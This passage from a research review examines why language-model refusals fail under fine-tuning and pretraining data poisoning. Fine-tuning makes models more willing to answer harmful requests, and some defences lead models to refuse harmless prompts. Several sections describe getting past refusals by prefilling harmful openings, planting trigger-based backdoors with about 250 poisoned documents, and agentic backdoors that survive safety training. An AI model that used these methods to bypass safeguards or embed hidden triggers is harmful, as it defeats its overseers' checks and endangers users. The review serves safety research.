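One of the requests asks how to break into someone's house, and Llama-2-7b-Chat starts its answer with "I cannot fulfill your request". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer can open only with "I", which begins a refusal, or "Step", which begins the instructions. The safety-trained model gives these probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the pretrained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at position 1 is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.2) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.8), or about 1.48. Now suppose both models are given nineteen tokens of burglary instructions to continue. The safety-trained model splits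 its probability 0.55 to 0.45 between two continuations and the pretrained model splits it evenly, so the divergence is about 0.005. In this example, safety training makes the model much less likely to start the instructions but barely changes how it continues them once they have begun.

Measurements of both Llama and Gemma models showed this pattern. Llama-2-7b-Chat normally gave almost no harmful answers, but when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of one, it produced harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time. Conversely, the pretrained Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made it start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

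Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, so the examples don't show a model beginning a harmful answer and then declining. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that would be penalized later in the response. A theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly shows that, under its assumptions, each step of safety training changes the later positions so little that the next step also has hardly any effect there.

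A customer's harmless examples nearly all begin by answering the question, so fine-tuning on them could easily disturb the first few tokens, on which refusal depends. If so, protecting those tokens should protect the refusals. Qi and colleagues tried this with a training objective that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limits the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning on chat summaries raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With the limit, the rate rose to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were almost as good. The limit reduced performance more on school maths, where accuracy was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

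The same harmless datasets hardly affected Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose harmfulness rate never rose above 3 per cent, even without the limit. Yet Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the opening tokens. Such shallow safety training may make a model easy to damage, but it doesn't explain why a given dataset damages one model and not another.

Developers can also make the training deeper. Qi and colleagues added 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Afterwards, the model continued a harmful five-token opening with harmful content only 2.8 per cent of the time. It also lost less safety in benign fine-tuning, though hostile fine-tuning still worked. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as much as the standard method did. *Few Tokens,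 Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the 50 tokens whose probabilities safety training had changed most, and instead proposes protecting particular words during fine-tuning.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because both skills depend on the same weights, and training on the new data doesn't reward keeping the old skill. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and training on a customer's data as the second, and uses methods from continual learning to reduce forgetting.

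They gave a pretrained Llama-2-7B model safety training on 10,000 prompts, then fine-tuned it on school maths, film reviews or programming. After the maths training, it gave unsafe answers to 66.0 per cent of harmful requests. The rate was only 3.3 per cent for Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 after Qi and colleagues trained it on the same maths dataset. The two teams used different tests and settings, but the gap suggests that how well refusals survive depends heavily on how thorough the original safety training was.

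| Method | How it protects the safety training | Unsafe answers after maths training | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| DER | Repeats stored refusals during training | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would worsen stored refusals | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| LwF | Keeps internal numbers close to the starting model's | 2.7% | 20.4% |
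| MagMax | Merges the results of the two trainings afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |

DER did best overall. It stores 250 safety examples together with the starting model's scores for every possible next token, and penalises the model during fine-tuning if its scores move away from the stored ones. But it also made the model too cautious. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 per cent of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF needs no stored examples and refused only 3.0 per cent of those prompts. But its protection broke down when a fifth of the data was harmful, and the model gave unsafe answers to 55.6 per cent of harmful requests.

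Reminders might also help a model that still recognises harmful requests but has stopped refusing them, so their success doesn't prove that the model had forgotten anything. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of seven and eight billion weights on 100 examples from Alpaca. One model's rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 85.7 per cent. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero, and ten seems very few for a model that has to relearn what counts as harmful.

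Guo and colleagues also forced damaged models to begin their answers with a stock apology. This cut harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one model, and they concluded that the model's knowledge of safety had survived. That inference is weak because an apology had much the same effect on the pretrained Llama-2 model, which had no safety training.

### A path that bends

Each possible setting of a model's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training is a path through that space. Safety seems to be sensitive to movement in only a few directions. If fine-tuning moved the weights at random, it would almost entirely miss those directions. With ten sensitive directions and a billion weights, they would account for, on average, one part in 100 million of the squared length of the move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*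 that fine-tuning can start out by missing these directions and then curve towards them.

Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts. Below, g is the gradient, the direction in which the fine-tuning loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. P keeps only the part of a movement that lies in the sensitive directions, and ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

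| Part of the condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | A few directions, d in number, account for nearly all of safety's sensitivity to the weights | Curvature of at least λ in each of the d directions, and at most ε in all others together |
| Initial orthogonality | Fine-tuning at first moves the weights hardly at all in those directions | ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε |
| Curvature coupling | As the weights move, the path turns towards those directions | ‖P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ |

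The curvature in the first row comes from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small movement in each direction changes the model's probabilities for safe answers. The paper's formal definition also weights the third quantity by this curvature, but the simpler form here is enough to show where the main result comes from. When the condition holds, the distance moved in the sensitive directions early in training grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴.

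A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero. The customer's loss is −x + cxy, and the safety loss is λy²/2, so only y matters for safety. Training moves each weight down the slope of the customer's loss:

dx/dt = 1 − cy, and dy/dt = −cx

At the start x is zero, so y doesn't move, and a safety check on the first update would find nothing wrong. As x grows to about t, the gradient in y becomes nonzero, and y moves to about −ct²/2. Substituting this into the safety loss gives λc²t⁴/8, where c plays the role of γ. Doubling the length of a short training run therefore multiplies the damage by sixteen. If c is zero, the path stays straight and safety is unharmed.

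The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only if all three parts of the condition hold. They measured only the first, finding that in small models a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Measuring the coupling would have taken too much computing, so they instead checked how much the final weight changes from seven datasets overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice overlapped about as much as openly harmful data, while most ordinary datasets overlapped much less. This pattern did not hold with LoRA. Even where the overlap matched the harm, it was measured only at the end of training, so it couldn't show that the weights had followed a curved path to get there.

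Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They measured movement along a "danger direction", which they had found by training a copy of the model on harmful data. The weights moved quickly in that direction at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. The late drop in the score resembles the fourth-power law, but the movement doesn't, because under the law the weights would start slowly and speed up. The danger direction may differ from the directions in the theory.

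Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered their model's safety curvature about a hundredfold across most layers, which complicates Springer and colleagues' account of safety as sitting in sharply curved directions. Lower curvature means that the same change to the model's weights does less damage to safety. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the curvature in part of the last layer elevenfold. Some of the initial drop may come from how they measured curvature, since their measure shrinks when a model already gives the desired refusals a high probability.

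Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has directions of its own. In five Llama and Qwen models, they located the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Fine-tuning along these directions made both maths training and harmful training more effective. When they removed the directions from an update trained on mixed data, the model became less harmful but worse at maths. They found the directions from weight changes instead of curvature, so the result doesn't refute the fourth-power law. It does count against any repair that assumes a developer can isolate safety without affecting ability.

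Researchers also disagree about how much of the damage a developer can avoid. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on keeping both safety and new skills, which depend partly on how similar the safety data are to the customer's data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training settings for much of the harm. They cut unsafe answers from 16 per cent to about 5 by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully. That result is consistent with a theory in which damage grows with the length of the path. But the fourth-power law covers only early training, so the theory can't explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later epochs.

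### Recognition without refusal

A refusal rate can't show whether a fine-tuned model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguishes them and answers anyway. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used probes to tell these possibilities apart. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. They fitted probes to eight chat models before fine-tuning, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of those versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points.

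At the last token of the request, the probes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at least 97.7 per cent of the time in every version of the model, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed formatting between the request and the answer. There, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in the versions that refused less, and to 87 per cent in the others.

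One request was for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, it scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B just before the model answered. After training on Alpaca, the score was 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After training on maths, the score was 1.01 and the model refused.

These results are consistent with fine-tuning weakening a model's refusals, but hard to reconcile with it making the model forget what is harmful. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly found that benign fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B hardly changed a measure of perceived harm but greatly increased a measure of compliance. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes, from the shape of the loss on harmful content, that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

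However, a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not be using it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals, though Guo and colleagues do make a causal claim. They copied the final layer's numbers from a safe model into its fine-tuned version at the start of the answer, which restored 96.9 per cent of the fine-tuned model's preference for refusing. But those numbers almost determine the next word, so copying them is close to copying the answer. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues examined, the change was already visible halfway through the layers.

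### Which harmless examples do the most damage

The type of training data strongly affected how often refusals weakened in the main LoRA experiments by Cao and colleagues. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, training on Dolly in 18 of 21, and training on a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Maths problems and medical exam questions almost never weakened refusals, except in one model, where maths did so in every run. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that open-ended questions with long answers did the most harm.

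Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer a reason why some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the new training data pair such a request with a helpful answer, the model has to learn to comply where it would have refused, just as it would if trained on harmful material. It may then also comply with harmful requests that it never saw in training.

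The carry-over occurred only when the model was at first strongly inclined to refuse the training examples and no superficial pattern let it learn to answer them while leaving its other refusals alone. Llama-3.1-8B at first refused about nine in ten requests in each of two harmless training sets. After training on the set with an easy pattern, it failed to refuse 5 per cent of harmful test requests, compared with 69 per cent after training on the set without one. Each figure comes from one run, and the test only looked for refusal phrases, but the gap is very large.

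The examples in this experiment were artificial, but a hospital or computer security firm probably has many real questions that a cautious model would wrongly refuse. Correcting those refusals may be why it wants to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on its data could be risky even if the data passes every content filter. A developer could check for this risk beforehand by measuring how often the starting model refuses the customer's examples.

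Removing the worst examples reduces the weakening of refusals but does not prevent it. Some earlier work attributed the weakening to a minority of examples whose updates conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and its rate of harmful answers still rose from 6.2 to 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for 100 random examples.

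### What follows for repairs

Shallow training and recognition without refusal are consistent with each other. Qi and colleagues had found that refusal depends on the first few words of an answer, and Cao and colleagues saw the change where the model computes the first word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model still recognizes harm later in the answer. Its internal numbers show stronger signs of harmfulness as a harmful answer gets longer, and the signs are clearest if someone inserts the formatting that normally opens an answer. A system could use that signal to stop partway, even when the opening words did not refuse.

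The forgetting account conflicts with this only if it means that the model can no longer recognise what is harmful. Replay should help whether the model has lost that knowledge or only the habit of refusing, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. The amount of training needed to restore refusals is more informative. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, ten examples were enough, which suggests that the model had lost the habit rather than the knowledge.

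The geometric account describes how the weights move, and it could be compatible with any of the others. If the weights follow a curved path, protection fixed at the start of training should fail, and protection that adjusts throughout training should do better. The comparison by Alssum and colleagues roughly fits this prediction. EWC, which decides at the start which weights to protect, left 44.8 per cent of answers unsafe, while A-GEM, which checks each update against stored refusals, left 0.9 per cent. But the methods differ in other ways, and A-GEM ignores curvature, which Springer and colleagues think a lasting defence must take into account. Limiting the size of the changes may only delay the damage. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA gave harmful answers to 2.4 per cent of requests after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8 per cent after 5,000.

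If recognition of harmful requests survives fine-tuning, a company could also screen requests with a probe fitted to the starting model. The simulation by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues suggested that small shifts in a model's internal numbers would disable such a classifier. Cao and colleagues found that real fine-tuning shifted these numbers considerably in the models they tested, yet probes that read them at the end of the request still worked. Even before fine-tuning, the probes were less reliable on requests from collections not used to fit them, so a company would have to test a probe on the kinds of request its users send.

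## Surveys of fine-tuned models in use

In almost every experiment so far, researchers made the fine-tuned models they tested. They chose the training data and settings, kept a copy of the starting model, and knew what had changed. People who publish fine-tuned models also choose the data and settings, but for their own reasons, and they often record few of those choices. In surveys, researchers test these published models as they are. They can cover combinations of data and methods that a laboratory might never try, but they lose much of the control that made the experiments persuasive.

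### One hundred models

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 models in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. Some were widely deployed medical and legal models. Others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers examined alongside the originals to see the effects of known changes. They tested the models on both general-purpose and field-specific safety benchmarks. A general-purpose benchmark might include a request for malware, while a medical one might include a request for help breaching a patient's confidentiality.

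Benign fine-tuning changed benchmark results a great deal, but in no consistent direction. A fine-tuned model often did better than its starting model on one benchmark and worse on another. This is harder for a hospital or law firm to allow for than a uniform decline.

Some of the disagreement may be real, since a model could become more careful with medical records and also more likely to write malware. Conflicting benchmark results from *SafeTune* and from Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that some may come from the measurements. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recommends repeating both the training and the tests before estimating how safe a model is. A buyer can repeat the tests on a published model, but can't repeat the training if the publisher hasn't released the recipe.

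Khan and colleagues direct their conclusion at governance, where safety assessments typically cover only the starting model and assume that its safety carries over to later versions. The survey is good evidence against that assumption because results can move a long way in either direction. Even if the average change were zero, a test of the starting model would be a poor guide to the safety of any particular later version.

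### Medical models and their general-purpose counterparts

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their paired general-purpose models. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated hospital room. Given a description of the room and an instruction, the model either refused or chose from 11 robot skills, such as moving somewhere or picking something up.

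The researchers used AI models to write 270 harmful instructions, including one to ignore an emergency alarm and one to give a patient another patient's medication. They then used GPT-5.4 to judge the responses against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that breached at least one principle.

On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than their counterparts', but the medical model did better in only 7 of the 14 pairs. If medical training made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 45 per cent of the time (p = 0.451).

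The average change was small, but individual models changed in opposite directions. The UltraMedical models violated the principles less often than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did so more often. Google's MedGemma was worse than its counterpart at four billion weights and better at 27 billion. Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate overall effect. Some models also had little room to get worse, since the 17 Llama models in the study had an average violation rate of 80.7 per cent.

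A few of the instructions are debatable. One is to increase the oxygen supply from a life support machine immediately, which a nurse might have good reason to ask the robot to do. GPT models wrote, checked and judged most of the material, so they may have missed the same errors at each stage, and the researchers themselves checked only 45 responses. These problems affect both models in a pair, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute rates.

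The choice of starting model seems to have mattered more than medical training. Across all 72 models in the study, the median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight ones. Yet rules on patient data often make it hard to send records to an outside company, which pushes hospitals towards open-weight models they can run themselves.

Nakao and Takemoto also tested the 17 worst models with reminders to behave responsibly added to their input. The reminders cut the models' average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. They also made the smaller MedGemma model almost useless, as it refused 96.3 per cent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 per cent. A hospital that added the reminder after testing the model would have changed the system's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

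A medical model can also be unsafe if it misjudges a patient's condition, even without following a harmful instruction. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and a version fine-tuned on medical consultations and exam questions for this kind of failure. Each model received cases in a clean form and again with a complication, such as a patient who denies drinking although blood tests suggest alcohol-related liver damage.

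| Measure under stress | Qwen3-8B | After medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements reversed when the patient contradicted the findings | 9 of 33 | 14 of 28 |
| Correct judgements of urgency reversed by everyday wording | 8 of 38 | 10 of 34 |
| Cases where changing the patient's description changed the facts found | 6 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Information score with irrelevant detail added | 1.17 | 0.64 |
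| Information score with events out of order | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Information score with emotional language | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The information score is higher when a model finds the relevant facts, includes little else, and keeps its reply short. The best models in the study scored between 4 and 6. In Shen and colleagues' figures, the medical version is worse on five of the six safety measures, although they describe it as worse on all of them. The score with emotional language improved, but both versions did so badly on it that the improvement hardly matters.

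The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers one training recipe and 40 cases per measure, and the significance tests don't compare the two Qwen versions directly. The fairness measure in the third row also may not isolate bias. In Shen and colleagues' printed example, a 45-year-old male engineer has a crushing pain in his chest, while the supposedly equivalent 68-year-old female cleaner talks mostly about her itchy feet and mentions that her chest felt a bit tight. A model could miss her chest symptom because of how she describes it.

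The medical version was right about urgency in 34 of 40 clean cases, against 38 for the starting model. On the cases used to test contradictions, it was right in 28, against 33 for the starting model. A hospital that ran both versions on the clean cases would have had some reason to look further, although Shen and colleagues write that scores on clean cases gave no warning of the decline.

### A sample from Hugging Face

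The medical studies began with models that have a recognised purpose, whereas Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, began with Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In January 2026 they collected records of 2,688 models derived from four popular open-weight models with one to two billion weights. A keyword search on fine-tuning and safety narrowed these to 1,298, and an AI model then read their model cards, the descriptions that publishers attach.

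Only 362 of the 1,298 cards named the training data, and 147 documented any aim or measure related to safety. Some of those 147 mention safety because the publisher had deliberately removed refusals. Someone who downloads one of these models will usually have to rely mostly on their own tests to judge its safety.

Han and Takahashi chose models by hand from the better-documented cards to get a range of tasks and methods. They compared eight descendants of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the safety-trained versions of those two models. The safety score averages five benchmarks, and a second score measures willingness to answer harmless requests. The table gives changes for some of the models, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model did worse.

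| Published model | Purpose | Safety | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | −14 | −1 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | Removal of refusals | −2 | −2 |
| CyberXP Agent (Llama) | Assessing cyber threats | −2 | +10 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Following instructions | +6 | −1 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Programming | −13 | −9 |
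| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Screening content | 0 | −23 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | Using software tools | +18 | −30 |

A model's purpose was a poor guide to its safety. Aegis-SFT-DPO, trained on data meant to make models safer, lost more safety than almost any other model. The tool-using Qwen model gained the most, but it also refused far more harmless requests, so part of its gain may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

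On average, the Llama descendants lost 4.9 points of safety and the Qwen descendants gained 0.7. The Llama average is misleading because one of the eight models counted as descendants is the pretrained model from which Meta made the safety-trained version. Excluding that model reduces the average loss to 3.1 points, and also excluding Aegis-SFT-DPO reduces it to about 1.3. Neither average is an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole, since the researchers deliberately included unsafe models and chose from the better-documented ones.

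The scoring is a bigger problem. Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote, but in a check of about 276,000 items they agreed unanimously on only 22.4 per cent, less than the 25 per cent expected from three coin tosses. The majority verdicts agreed well with an outside AI judge on HarmBench, but less well on open-ended questions about cyberattacks. One model also lost only two points even though its publisher had set out to remove its refusals, so either the removal largely failed or the tests were not sensitive enough to detect it. Differences of a few points in this study therefore mean very little, though the largest ones are harder to dismiss.

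Han and Takahashi built a repair for people who download a model without its training recipe. They use the safety-trained model to calculate one small adjustment to the weights, which takes a minute or two, and add it to any of that model's descendants. The repair raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. But three of the eight models got worse on an overall score that also counted cybersecurity, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability, so the repair has to be tested on each model that receives it.

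Researchers can attribute a change to fine-tuning in a before-and-after experiment, but often can't in a survey of published models. The publisher of a medical model may have started with the pretrained model instead of the safety-trained one, or added safety training afterwards. UltraMedical's better results, for example, could come from its medical data, its training method, or something else its developers did. The controlled adaptations that Khan and colleagues included help, but only for models whose history is known.

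Surveys also provide little information about how many people a weakness affects. Hugging Face listed about 1.7 million downloads of Llama-3.2-1B when Han and Takahashi took their census. Each download may come from one person, a company with a million customers or an automated script, and the figure covers only the original model, not the hundreds of models derived from it. None of these studies observed an injury, either. Nakao and Takemoto's robot was simulated, and the other studies used prompts written for tests. The studies show what published models will do when asked, but they did not measure how often people make such requests or act on the answers.

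### Who must retest a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

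Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and the furniture shop fine-tunes it on 5,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, or five million tokens in total. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the shop would have to train on about five trillion tokens, a million times as many, to become a provider. Even above the threshold, anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document the modification and its training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and test them against attack.

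The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safeguards. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's purpose. A company that adapts a general-purpose system to decide who gets a loan or a job can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to test it and manage its risks, however little computing the company used.

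California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning. Before releasing a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, such a developer must publish a report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't prescribe a test of whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests.

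New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is also aimed at large frontier developers. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither New York's law nor California's requires a hospital to retest an open-weight model with eight billion weights after fine-tuning it. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. Unless another law applies, such as the rules on medical devices, the hospital decides whether to retest the model.

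## Experiments: what internet text does during pretraining

The fine-tuning experiments and the surveys all involved models that had already been pretrained. To measure what the raw text contributes, researchers pretrain several models in the same way except for some of the data, then compare them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $35,000 for each model of seven billion weights. Researchers therefore use small models and often train each version only once.

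### Two hundred and fifty documents

Anyone can publish a web page, so someone could plant text online to teach future models a hidden behaviour, an attack called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of such an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

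The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in that text. The documents were meant to teach a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. The team also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

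Planting 100 documents had no clear effect, but planting 250 worked at every model size. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model normally trained on, and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the planted share was more than twenty times smaller.

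Souly and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that targeted a safeguard, the model's refusals, whereas gibberish is only a nuisance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary test would have shown a normal refusal rate.

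In their pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They didn't test whether the behaviour would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted tendency to switch languages.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the first gap by simulating planted text on real crawled pages and running the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They estimate that such text could reach the final dataset through about 0.13 per cent of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters removed roughly 94 per cent of the pages that reached them with planted text, but they removed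 nearly as many of the same kinds of page without it, so they were probably not detecting the attack. Other developers' filters may work better or worse.

The evidence on the second gap is mixed. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included planted text favouring one company over a rival. When the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, it shifted the models' preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

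*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous planted behaviour, a harmful action by an AI agent. At the same share of the data, the behaviour survived later training on clean data, including safety examples and reinforcement learning. In the most successful version, the share of test prompts on which the agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. The teams planted different behaviours in different ways, so the results don't settle whether size makes a model more vulnerable. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning also depends on how far training has progressed.

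The figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to hold for harder behaviours. When Hu and colleagues used a different trigger and only 2,500 documents, their largest model took the harmful action on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to plant the gibberish behaviour.

### Text about AI itself

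Web text might also affect safety without anyone intending it. Novels, news articles and research papers describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model could learn from them how an AI is likely to behave. Tice and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

One version trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed material about AI, discarding about 9 per cent of the documents. Other versions trained on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. These documents showed the systems behaving badly for some versions and well for others. When the team spread the added documents throughout training, they made up about 1 per cent of the data. In further versions, the team added about a tenth as many tokens in a short final stage.

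The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer on the 2,671 questions that matched the added documents. All versions had the same safety training. For the last column, the input also began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant.

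| Pretraining text | Before safety training | After safety training | After, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Material about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Misbehaving AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
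| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large and fairly lasting effect. Before safety training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned answer 35.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. After safety training, the gap was 21.7 points, or 28.6 when the models were told they were AI assistants, so roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the original gap remained. The gap was almost as large on the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents. The models had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions, although the dilemmas were of a similar kind.

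Documents about misbehaving AIs had a less consistent effect. When they were spread throughout pretraining, the model did slightly worse than the ordinary version at first, but better after safety training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with more experience of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, none of the main versions was trained on a matching amount of neutral AI-written text, so the extra documents could have helped for some other reason. When the documents came at the end of pretraining, the model was still 10.8 points worse than the ordinary version after safety training. This could matter for developers who update an existing model with recent web pages, since those pages also come late in training.

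The comparison closest to real web text is between the ordinary version and the one without material about AI. Removing that material cut misaligned answers by 13.8 points before safety training and by only 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the instructions in the input. Web text about AI seems to matter, but far less than a large set of documents written for the purpose.

Tice and colleagues trained each version of their model only once, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions instead of tasks to carry out. The questions were about an AI's own conduct, so the results don't show whether a model will refuse a user's harmful request. Better ordinary training may achieve much the same as the added documents. OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model of similar size, chose the misaligned answer 15.2 per cent of the time without such documents. The benefit of the documents persisted through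 further benign training, but they did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Subliminal learning

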